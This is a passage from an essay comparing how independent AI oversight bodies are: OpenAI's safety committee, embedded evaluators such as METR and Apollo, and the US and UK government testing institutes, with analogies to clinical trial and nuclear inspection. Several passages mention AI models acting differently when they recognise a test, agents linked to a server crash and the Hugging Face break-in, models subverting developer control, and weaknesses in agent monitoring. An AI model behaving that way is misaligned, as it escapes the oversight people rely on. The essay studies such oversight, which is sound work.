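The sponsor and committee usually agree in advance on how strong the evidence of benefit must be to stop early, because repeated looks at the data increase the chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect and the committee tests for a difference five times during the trial, using the usual 5 percent threshold each time, it has about a 14 percent chance of finding one at least once. The common O'Brien-Fleming rule reduces this risk by requiring overwhelming evidence at first and less later. With five evenly spaced looks, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug does nothing) must be below about 0.000005 at the first look and 0.041 at the last.

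An AI lab that reruns a safety test until its model passes gets too many chances at a favourable result. The lab and a panel could fix the number of attempts and the pass mark beforehand, so that the lab couldn't lower the standard after seeing a bad score.

A committee that only gives advice can still stop an expensive project. In December 2006, the committee monitoring a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib, with about 15,000 patients, found 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group, and recommended stopping. Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug that weekend, although it had reportedly spent about $800 million on it. Ignoring the advice would have been hard to defend in court if more patients had died, which gave the committee far more influence than its formal powers suggest.

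Committees can have conflicts of interest too. In a trial of the painkiller Vioxx, the committee monitoring the trial saw more heart problems among patients taking the drug but let it continue. *What Have We Learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz et al., 2007) reported that the committee's chair had a family shareholding in Merck, which made Vioxx, and received a consulting contract from the company shortly before the trial ended. This doesn't prove that the ties influenced the committee, because patients in the other group were taking naproxen, which might have protected their hearts and made Vioxx look worse by comparison.

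No one seems to have randomly assigned some clinical trials to have an independent panel and others to have none, so it is hard to say how many patients these panels have saved.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more formal power than a data monitoring committee, but probably less control over the information it sees. Until September 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI then turned it into an oversight committee without Sam Altman. According to The Decoder, its members at that point were Zico Kolter as chair, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony executive Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 seems to have brought the membership to five.

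The committee's powers come largely from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) made the committee part of the OpenAI Foundation, not of the corporation, and gave it an effective right of approval over the corporation's safety and security decisions. The committee can also require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. In these decisions, its members must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general also secured the committee's power to halt releases (Delaware News, 2025).

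| | Data monitoring committee | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Usually the trial's sponsor | The OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Members' other roles | Members shouldn't work for the sponsor | Most members appear to sit on the commercial arm's board too |
| Who sees the evidence first | The committee and, ideally, an outside statistician | The company's employees, who run most of the tests |
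| What it can do | Advise the sponsor to stop | Require safeguards or halt a release |

Altman left the committee but remains on the board it belongs to. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by two advocacy groups that have criticised the restructuring, found that every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Christiano, whose appointment the review doesn't mention, is only an observer on the corporation's board. The other three committee members therefore help oversee the business whose releases they may have to delay. The agreement with California gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have at least one director besides Kolter who wasn't also on the corporation's board, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that condition.

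Dual directors aren't necessarily lenient, and they learn about the company's plans earlier than an outsider would. But they are in a similar position to the Boeing employees who had to represent the regulator while working for the manufacturer. Dual directors are required to consider only the mission, but this rule doesn't remove the pressure they may feel from colleagues they also have to run a company with.

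Kolter has given the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers. In a November 2025 interview, he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. In May 2026, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. He didn't give the dates or name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee had found serious dangers or only wanted more time to read the results.

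The committee's part in the Hugging Face break-in is unknown. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June but advised that they didn't need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations three days later, and the attack followed within the week. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the committee heard about any of this beforehand. OpenAI later said it would oversee the investigation.

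These events took place during testing, before any release, so a panel that mainly reviews finished models would have had no reason to step in. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, but to act during development, its members must learn quickly about problems in experiments involving hundreds of agents. They do this job part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to helping them. The committee can presumably ask the company's employees for help, but then the people under review would be preparing much of the evidence.

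The agreement with California is meant to reduce this dependence. It entitles Kolter to everything the corporation's board regularly receives, and to anything else it receives about AI safety and security. But this helps only once information has reached the board. A data monitoring committee, by contrast, gets its figures from a statistician regardless of what the sponsor thinks of the figures.

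Employees could also take their concerns directly to the committee. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired addressed an open letter to the committee and other OpenAI bodies. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in. He said OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported.

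Outsiders can't judge who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the details of its investigation. Either way, managers control the jobs of the people who know most about the models. Other employees may keep quiet if they believe Korbak's account, even if it's wrong.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a process in which the committee can oversee safety decisions that an internal advisory group has reviewed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn, but it isn't publicly known whether the committee insisted on this or agreed with management, so the decision doesn't show how much influence the committee has.

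California has since sued the Foundation as well as the corporation. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

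Christiano has said the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (quoted in Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). The committee he joined doesn't yet make that easy. For each delay it requests, it could publish the date, the risk that prompted the request and what the company changed, perhaps after the model's release to avoid revealing commercial plans.

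### Evaluators that also sell tools or advice

Some AI evaluators are in a position like Andersen's because they assess models and also sell products or advice to the companies that make them. Goodfire is the clearest case among OpenAI's four outside assessors. It will use its own software platform to examine OpenAI's models during training, and much of its work is monitoring and debugging, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

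If Goodfire helps to fix a model and then reports on the model's safety, it will partly be judging its own work. Reporting that its software missed a problem could also put off customers. A firewall between its sales staff and its assessors wouldn't remove this second difficulty, because the assessors would still know whose software they were using.

Doing either job can also help with the other. Goodfire's engineers will probably see more while debugging a training run than an ordinary tester would in a short visit, much as auditors seem to have learned from doing their clients' tax work. A lab may also be more open with people who help solve its problems.

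An evaluator that wanted the public to rely on its reports would still need strict limits on both selling to a lab and assessing it. A rule like Sarbanes-Oxley's would let it sell monitoring software to a lab or assess that lab's safeguards, but not both. The rule would be expensive, since a firm that gave up one leading lab as a customer might lose a large part of its market. The weaker ISO rule for Type non-A bodies would let the same firm do both if it used different people. That might be practical for a company with hundreds of employees, but a small evaluator may have only one or two people who understand a particular method.

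The evaluator may also earn much less from the assessment than from the product. If a lab paid $200,000 for an assessment and $2 million a year for software, the evaluator could afford to lose the assessment but not the software contract. Readers would therefore need to know about all the business between the two companies, including any sales they were still negotiating when the evaluator wrote its report.

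## Can evaluators stay independent while working inside an AI company?

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but are based inside an AI company and use the company's internal systems. They can study how a model behaved during training and how staff reacted to warnings, which nobody could learn by testing the finished model. But the company decides which files and conversations they can access, and it can often see what they are looking at.

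External tests are also becoming harder to trust. Apollo Research (2026) pointed out that recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had speculated during evaluations that they might be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, and Apollo expects more capable models to get better at hiding that they have noticed. An embedded evaluator can instead read records of what a model did while company staff used it for real work.

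### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access" to its internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. That phrase doesn't specify how much access evaluators would get, since a new engineer may see only one project, while a head of safety can probably ask for almost anything.

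Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter with five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the lab and have full editorial control. They shouldn't have other significant business with it.
2. Labs should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them explain publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Labs may redact only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security, and must do so within a time limit.
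4. Labs shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Labs may withhold sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The fifth condition is a reasonable definition of employee-like access. The third also includes direct communication with company boards, which would give a body like OpenAI's safety committee a source of information besides OpenAI's managers.

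More than 100 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Other signatories lead organisations that might carry out the evaluations, such as Transluce and FAR.AI, and would benefit from better access and safer funding. Even these signatories didn't ask the labs to give up choosing their evaluators, so a company could meet all five conditions and still pick the organisation it found easiest to work with.

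### Anthropic's terms for METR

METR had already placed an employee at Anthropic for three weeks in early 2026 to look for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of AI agents. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report, but only some METR staff received a copy, which had redactions (METR, 2026). METR published more detailed findings in May.

Anthropic announced much better terms in October. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though one source said Anthropic had recently become more open. Under the announced terms, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

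Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

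These terms come close to what the Forum asked for on access and editorial control. But even narrow categories can cover most of the important information, as Anthropic showed when it heavily redacted METR's assessment of the company's research speed.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating a level of access between SecureBio's and METR's, at which evaluators receive more information than SecureBio does and can publish without approval. It is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to help large companies adopt Claude. If that partnership continues, Faculty may not meet the Forum's condition about other significant business.

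Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team this small would use most of its capacity to keep up with internal documents and would leave some things unreviewed. He still thought the arrangement was a real step forward.

### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

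OpenAI tried a more restricted arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to CNA, the two could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and the devices OpenAI gave them stayed on the premises.

They found several previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

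OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. The summary appeared on 22 October, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two organisations couldn't independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected more transparency next time.

OpenAI had a good reason to keep the full report private, because a detailed description of weaknesses in a monitoring system could help somebody exploit them. It's much harder to see how it would have harmed OpenAI for the summary to say how many passages the company had removed and why. Without that information, readers of a summary that lists a few problems can't tell whether OpenAI removed nothing or removed the most serious finding.

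A lack of time can limit an embedded evaluator as much as secrecy does. METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face break-in that summer. Their three researchers initially had two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analyses often left out key details or were wrong.

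### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares their terms, based on the companies' announcements, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, and on reporting by Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio. The payment terms shown for METR and Apollo reflect their general policies.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
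|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six people for four months | Apparently not announced | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in early 2027 | Apparently not announced |
| Scope | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
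| Payment | Usually a market fee | No fee, but labs supply access and tokens | No fee, but OpenAI pays for computing | Apparently not announced |
| Interviews | OpenAI selects the employees | No clear right to interviews | OpenAI approves the employees in advance | No clear right to interviews |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
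| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | Findings, after redaction, but no results about internal-only models | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessor's team. If it could reject people without giving a reason, it could choose an assessor and still keep out a researcher there who had criticised it.

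METR has more freedom than its row suggests. Within the chosen reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour), METR can set its own priorities and decide what to search for. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on what it will cover.

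Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Slack matters because people often mention a problem to colleagues long before anyone formally reports it. Zvi Mowshowitz added that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

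OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz also credited OpenAI for acting voluntarily and choosing credible partners.

The agreements don't give evaluators what most people would understand by employee-like access. Apollo's six people will examine four specific claims, including that training didn't encourage models to subvert human control and that no model has attempted this during internal use. This narrow scope may let them get further than Krell expects METR's team to get with a whole company. But readers could mistake the four assessments for a general verdict on OpenAI's safety.

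### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo can't freely publish what OpenAI employees tell it. It must either establish the information independently or have OpenAI confirm it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's records, it can publish the finding, subject to OpenAI's redactions. If the records are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers that it couldn't establish whether monitoring was continuous, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

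The rule is sensible because employees can misremember things or pass on rumours, so a formal statement from OpenAI is better evidence than a remark over lunch. OpenAI would also find it harder to change its account after attesting to it in writing.

How much readers learn from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses for harmless reasons. Suppose 20 percent of the statements Apollo asks about are damaging to OpenAI, and OpenAI refuses to attest to 90 percent of those. If it refuses only 10 percent of the harmless ones, a refused statement has about a 69 percent chance of being damaging. If its lawyers routinely refuse 60 percent of the harmless ones, the chance falls to about 27 percent. OpenAI could therefore make refusals nearly meaningless by refusing often. Apollo could make this visible by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many it received, if its contract allows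 that.

Asking for an attestation may also expose the person who talked, since only a few engineers might know about the monitoring gap. Apollo's interview rules add to this risk. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, but an employee with a complaint about their manager may not want to wait for the company's permission.

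### Keeping secrets from rivals

CNA reported that AI companies worry evaluators could carry proprietary information to competitors. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its researchers could later take jobs at either. Someone who had seen a successful training method might help a rival without copying any files, just by knowing which approach worked.

METR has a firewall for information about non-public models and controls which programs can run on its computers. But in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was accessed in either incident, according to its *Updates*. A lab could reasonably ask for more protection than METR's own systems provide.

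The usual security precautions make the evaluator less independent. If an evaluator works only on the company's laptop, the company may be able to see which documents they open and guess what they suspect. An escort protects the building but also notices which employees stop to talk to the evaluator. These precautions would reduce independence less if a security team kept the records and couldn't share them with the managers under assessment.

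The labs could also deal with the risk after an evaluator leaves. An evaluator might agree not to join or assess a competitor until the secrets have lost much of their value. Training methods change quickly, so six months or a year might be enough. Waiting would be a real sacrifice in a field with so few employers, so somebody would probably have to pay evaluators during the gap.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

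Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all helped with the Hugging Face investigation. In its first statement, reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal's sources said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

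All three dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI never explained what was wrong with how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. He believed he was actually fired for warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it, according to The Indian Express. In their open letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

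OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. It said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that it was still committed to embedding outside assessors, according to Financial Express. The company generally keeps individual employment matters private, so it may have evidence it hasn't published. If the three leaked trade secrets, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act. A lab that couldn't punish leaks would also be less willing to let evaluators in.

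Whether or not OpenAI meant the dismissals as retaliation, they could make other employees wary of evaluators. An engineer who knows what happened to METR's main technical contact may answer the evaluator's questions as briefly as possible. Wang went further, writing that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases. It could publish rules on what employees may tell an evaluator, and have someone outside the employees' management review any punishment for breaking those rules. Apollo's list of approved interviewees might help the people on it, because they know they have permission to talk. But the Forum's letter asks companies to protect only evaluators from retaliation, although an evaluator's best information may come from employees, who have much more to lose than evaluators do.

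Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, but METR got less than it had asked for. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

### More access gives the company more control

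An evaluator who tests a model over the internet depends on the company for access to the model and perhaps some documents. An embedded evaluator also needs a building pass, a laptop, permission to interview people and engineers willing to explain the code. The company can make the job harder by withdrawing any of these or answering questions slowly, and this can keep evidence out of the report without any censorship.

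The evaluator depends only partly on the labs. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than five times its 2024 revenue, so it could still pay its staff if both labs stopped hosting them. It would lose the access that makes much of its work possible, but it could say publicly why it had left, which would embarrass a lab that had boasted about its embedded evaluators.

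Embedding evaluators in a company can also make it safer without telling the public much. OpenAI could use the full 61-page report to fix its monitoring, while everyone else got only a summary. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect against blind spots and increase transparency. An evaluator with little independence may still be good at finding blind spots, since the company wants to hear about many of them. Independence matters most when the evaluator finds something the company doesn't want others to know.

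Whether deeper access is worth the company's extra control therefore depends mainly on what the evaluator can publish. METR's October terms at Anthropic seem better than testing from outside, because METR saw far more and could openly dispute redactions. The case for deeper access is weaker in the OpenAI pilot, where METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions on their own, but the public still learned of weaknesses that nobody could have found from outside.

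### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

UA.News reported that Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also uses resident inspectors. It began stationing them at nuclear power plants in the late 1970s and extended the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It has normally kept at least two at each site, and specialist teams visit to examine particular systems.

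A resident inspector at a nuclear plant works there every day but is employed by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The plant must provide an office and give inspectors the same immediate access as its regular employees. Plant staff may not tell each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The plant pays for inspections through fees, but the NRC sets the rates and decides whom to send. Inspectors can't own shares in the companies they regulate.

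The NRC also handles secrets and retaliation differently from the AI companies. A plant owner who wants to keep information out of the public record must explain why, and the NRC decides whether to withhold it. Federal rules prohibit owners from punishing employees who take safety concerns to the NRC, and the NRC can fine owners who break those rules. Neither protection settles every dispute, but both let someone other than the company judge its conduct. OpenAI, by contrast, judges its own case when it decides whether to attest to an employee's statement.

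Even with these protections, resident inspectors can miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The corrosion had developed over several years while inspectors worked on site. The NRC's own review found that the agency had known about the leaks and failed to follow up on them properly. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection largely to spare the owner the cost. The NRC disputed that conclusion.

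The NRC has limited inspectors to about seven years at one site to keep them from growing too close to the plant's staff. That gives them time to learn how the plant works, but it may be far too long to prevent familiarity. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of banks before the financial crisis. He reported that supervisors had been too deferential, and one told him they had seen this deference set in within three weeks. That is one person's recollection, but if it is typical, even Apollo's four months at OpenAI would be long enough for evaluators to become deferential.

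Rotation would also be harder to arrange in AI. The NRC can move an inspector from one owner's plant to another's without much risk, since many US plants use similar reactor designs and their owners have few technical secrets from each other. An evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would bring knowledge that Anthropic wants to keep from its competitors. METR could instead bring people back to its own research after a few months inside a lab, but it would need enough qualified staff to replace them.

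## Are government testing institutes more independent?

A nuclear plant can't dismiss an inspector who finds a fault, because the inspector works for the government. The United States and the United Kingdom also employ AI testers. The US testers work at a small centre in the Commerce Department, and the UK testers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI). AI companies don't pay them, but politicians control the testers' budgets, and the companies still decide whether to hand over their models.

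### What public funding changes

A government institute charges labs no fees and has no contracts for them to renew, so a lab can't cut its income after a harsh report. Labs also can't buy shares in it. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described AISI's researchers as looking for dangers without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry.

Personal ties to AI companies remain. Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025 soon after leaving government. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer until September 2026, had previously worked at OpenAI, as had Paul Christiano at the US centre. Governments would struggle to avoid hiring people with such ties, since nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

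For a year after leaving an employer, US officials must generally stay out of specific matters involving it, unless their agency makes an exception. UK civil servants need permission to take some outside jobs in the first one or two years after they leave government, depending on their seniority. Neither rule stops a tester from hoping for a job at a lab, and stricter rules would make it harder to hire people whom the labs can pay far more.

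A government may also have its own reasons to protect a lab. The US centre's duties, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. If the centre found a serious danger in an American model, the finding could give a foreign regulator a reason to impose the kind of rules the centre is supposed to resist.

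### The US centre and its voluntary agreements

President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported. Its main role stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

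In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). By mid-October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre can't require a company to submit a model, so it signs voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made agreements in May 2026. The centre tests mainly for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and gives the company feedback that it doesn't have to act on.

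Hatheway argues that the centre isn't independent of industry, even if its tests are rigorous. Companies also help to develop the tests. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it is bringing technical expertise and operational experience to the evaluation methods of both governments' institutes. Microsoft may know better than any official how its products fail, but it also learns how officials plan to look for failures when it helps with the methods.

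In June 2026, Trump asked companies to submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. This too was voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Outsiders don't know exactly what companies have agreed to, because the administration has kept the testing framework secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration declined to produce key documents even after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

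A lab might not feel entirely free to refuse, since the government had shown in June 2026 that it could restrict Anthropic's models through export controls. But the centre didn't control that decision. It seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the results had little influence. The outcome depended more on competing presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

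### White House control

In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. It could have been reasonable to worry about a recent Anthropic employee testing Anthropic's competitors, though recusal might have addressed some of that concern. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

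In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out Trump's new order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House also had the centre remove its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman said the administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. Withholding a report can be reasonable if it would teach attackers how to misuse a model, but that doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know which companies have agreed to testing.

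The centre has continued to publish some work since the June instruction. In July, NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The centre and AISI then published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). More recently, according to a NIST news list, the centre issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. But the model assessments it has published since the instruction appear to cover only Chinese models, so Americans can't read their government's findings about the newest models from US labs.

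The White House then took a more direct role in running the centre. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the administration's decisions on AI.

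On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Both knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

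Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Other people think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Associated Press reported no case in which the White House had changed a finding.

Informal reporting would make such a change harder to detect. A written order to withhold a result leaves a record that Congress or a court can request, but if an aide says on the phone that a draft sounds alarmist, a tester may soften it without anyone outside the conversation finding out.

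Some of the companies that the centre tests have defended it. OpenAI asked the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. The company may value the staff's expertise, but it may also prefer them to security officials who could delay its releases.

A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's existing work into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but a law can't guarantee officials will let it work freely. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, for example, is legally required to publish its annual reports online. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about 74 percent of its staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget. The office later put its reports behind a login for people with a Defense Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon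 scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports.

### The UK institute and Ian Hogarth's investments

AISI began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial budget of £100 million. That June, the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had invested in more than 50 AI startups, to chair it. Two months earlier, he had argued in the Financial Times that companies should slow their race to build "God-like AI".

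Hogarth agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and in companies that made safety tools for those models. A safety-tool company could gain customers if the taskforce warned about a danger its product addressed. The terms apparently let him remain a partner at Plural, the venture capital firm he co-founded, and keep stakes in startups that only used other companies' models. The taskforce's work could affect those startups too, though less directly.

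In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. They were entitled to set its priorities, and setting them is different from changing test results. But a lab whose model discriminates against some users still benefits if the institute doesn't test for bias.

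Jade Leung's roles show how closely the institute works with the rest of government. Until the end of September 2026, she was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The adviser's work covered economic growth as well as national security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The AI minister credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. She therefore helped lead the testing of AI companies while advising a government that wanted the industry's investment. Holding both jobs also let her take AISI's findings directly to the Prime Minister. The US centre's leaders probably lacked comparable access for much of 2026.

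Leung left both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government's announcement doesn't list the financial interests she had to declare or give up, so readers can't tell from it whether Hogarth's terms apply to her. Civil servants normally have to declare relevant interests to their department, but this helps outsiders only if the department publishes them.

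Like the US centre, AISI depends on companies' consent. According to UK AISI, the UK government has memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. Such memorandums usually aren't legally binding. The government also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading labs still hadn't given AISI access to unreleased models, months after they backed government testing at a summit in Britain. By the end of that year, UK AISI had published pre-release evaluations of models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

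### Budget, dismissal, access and publication

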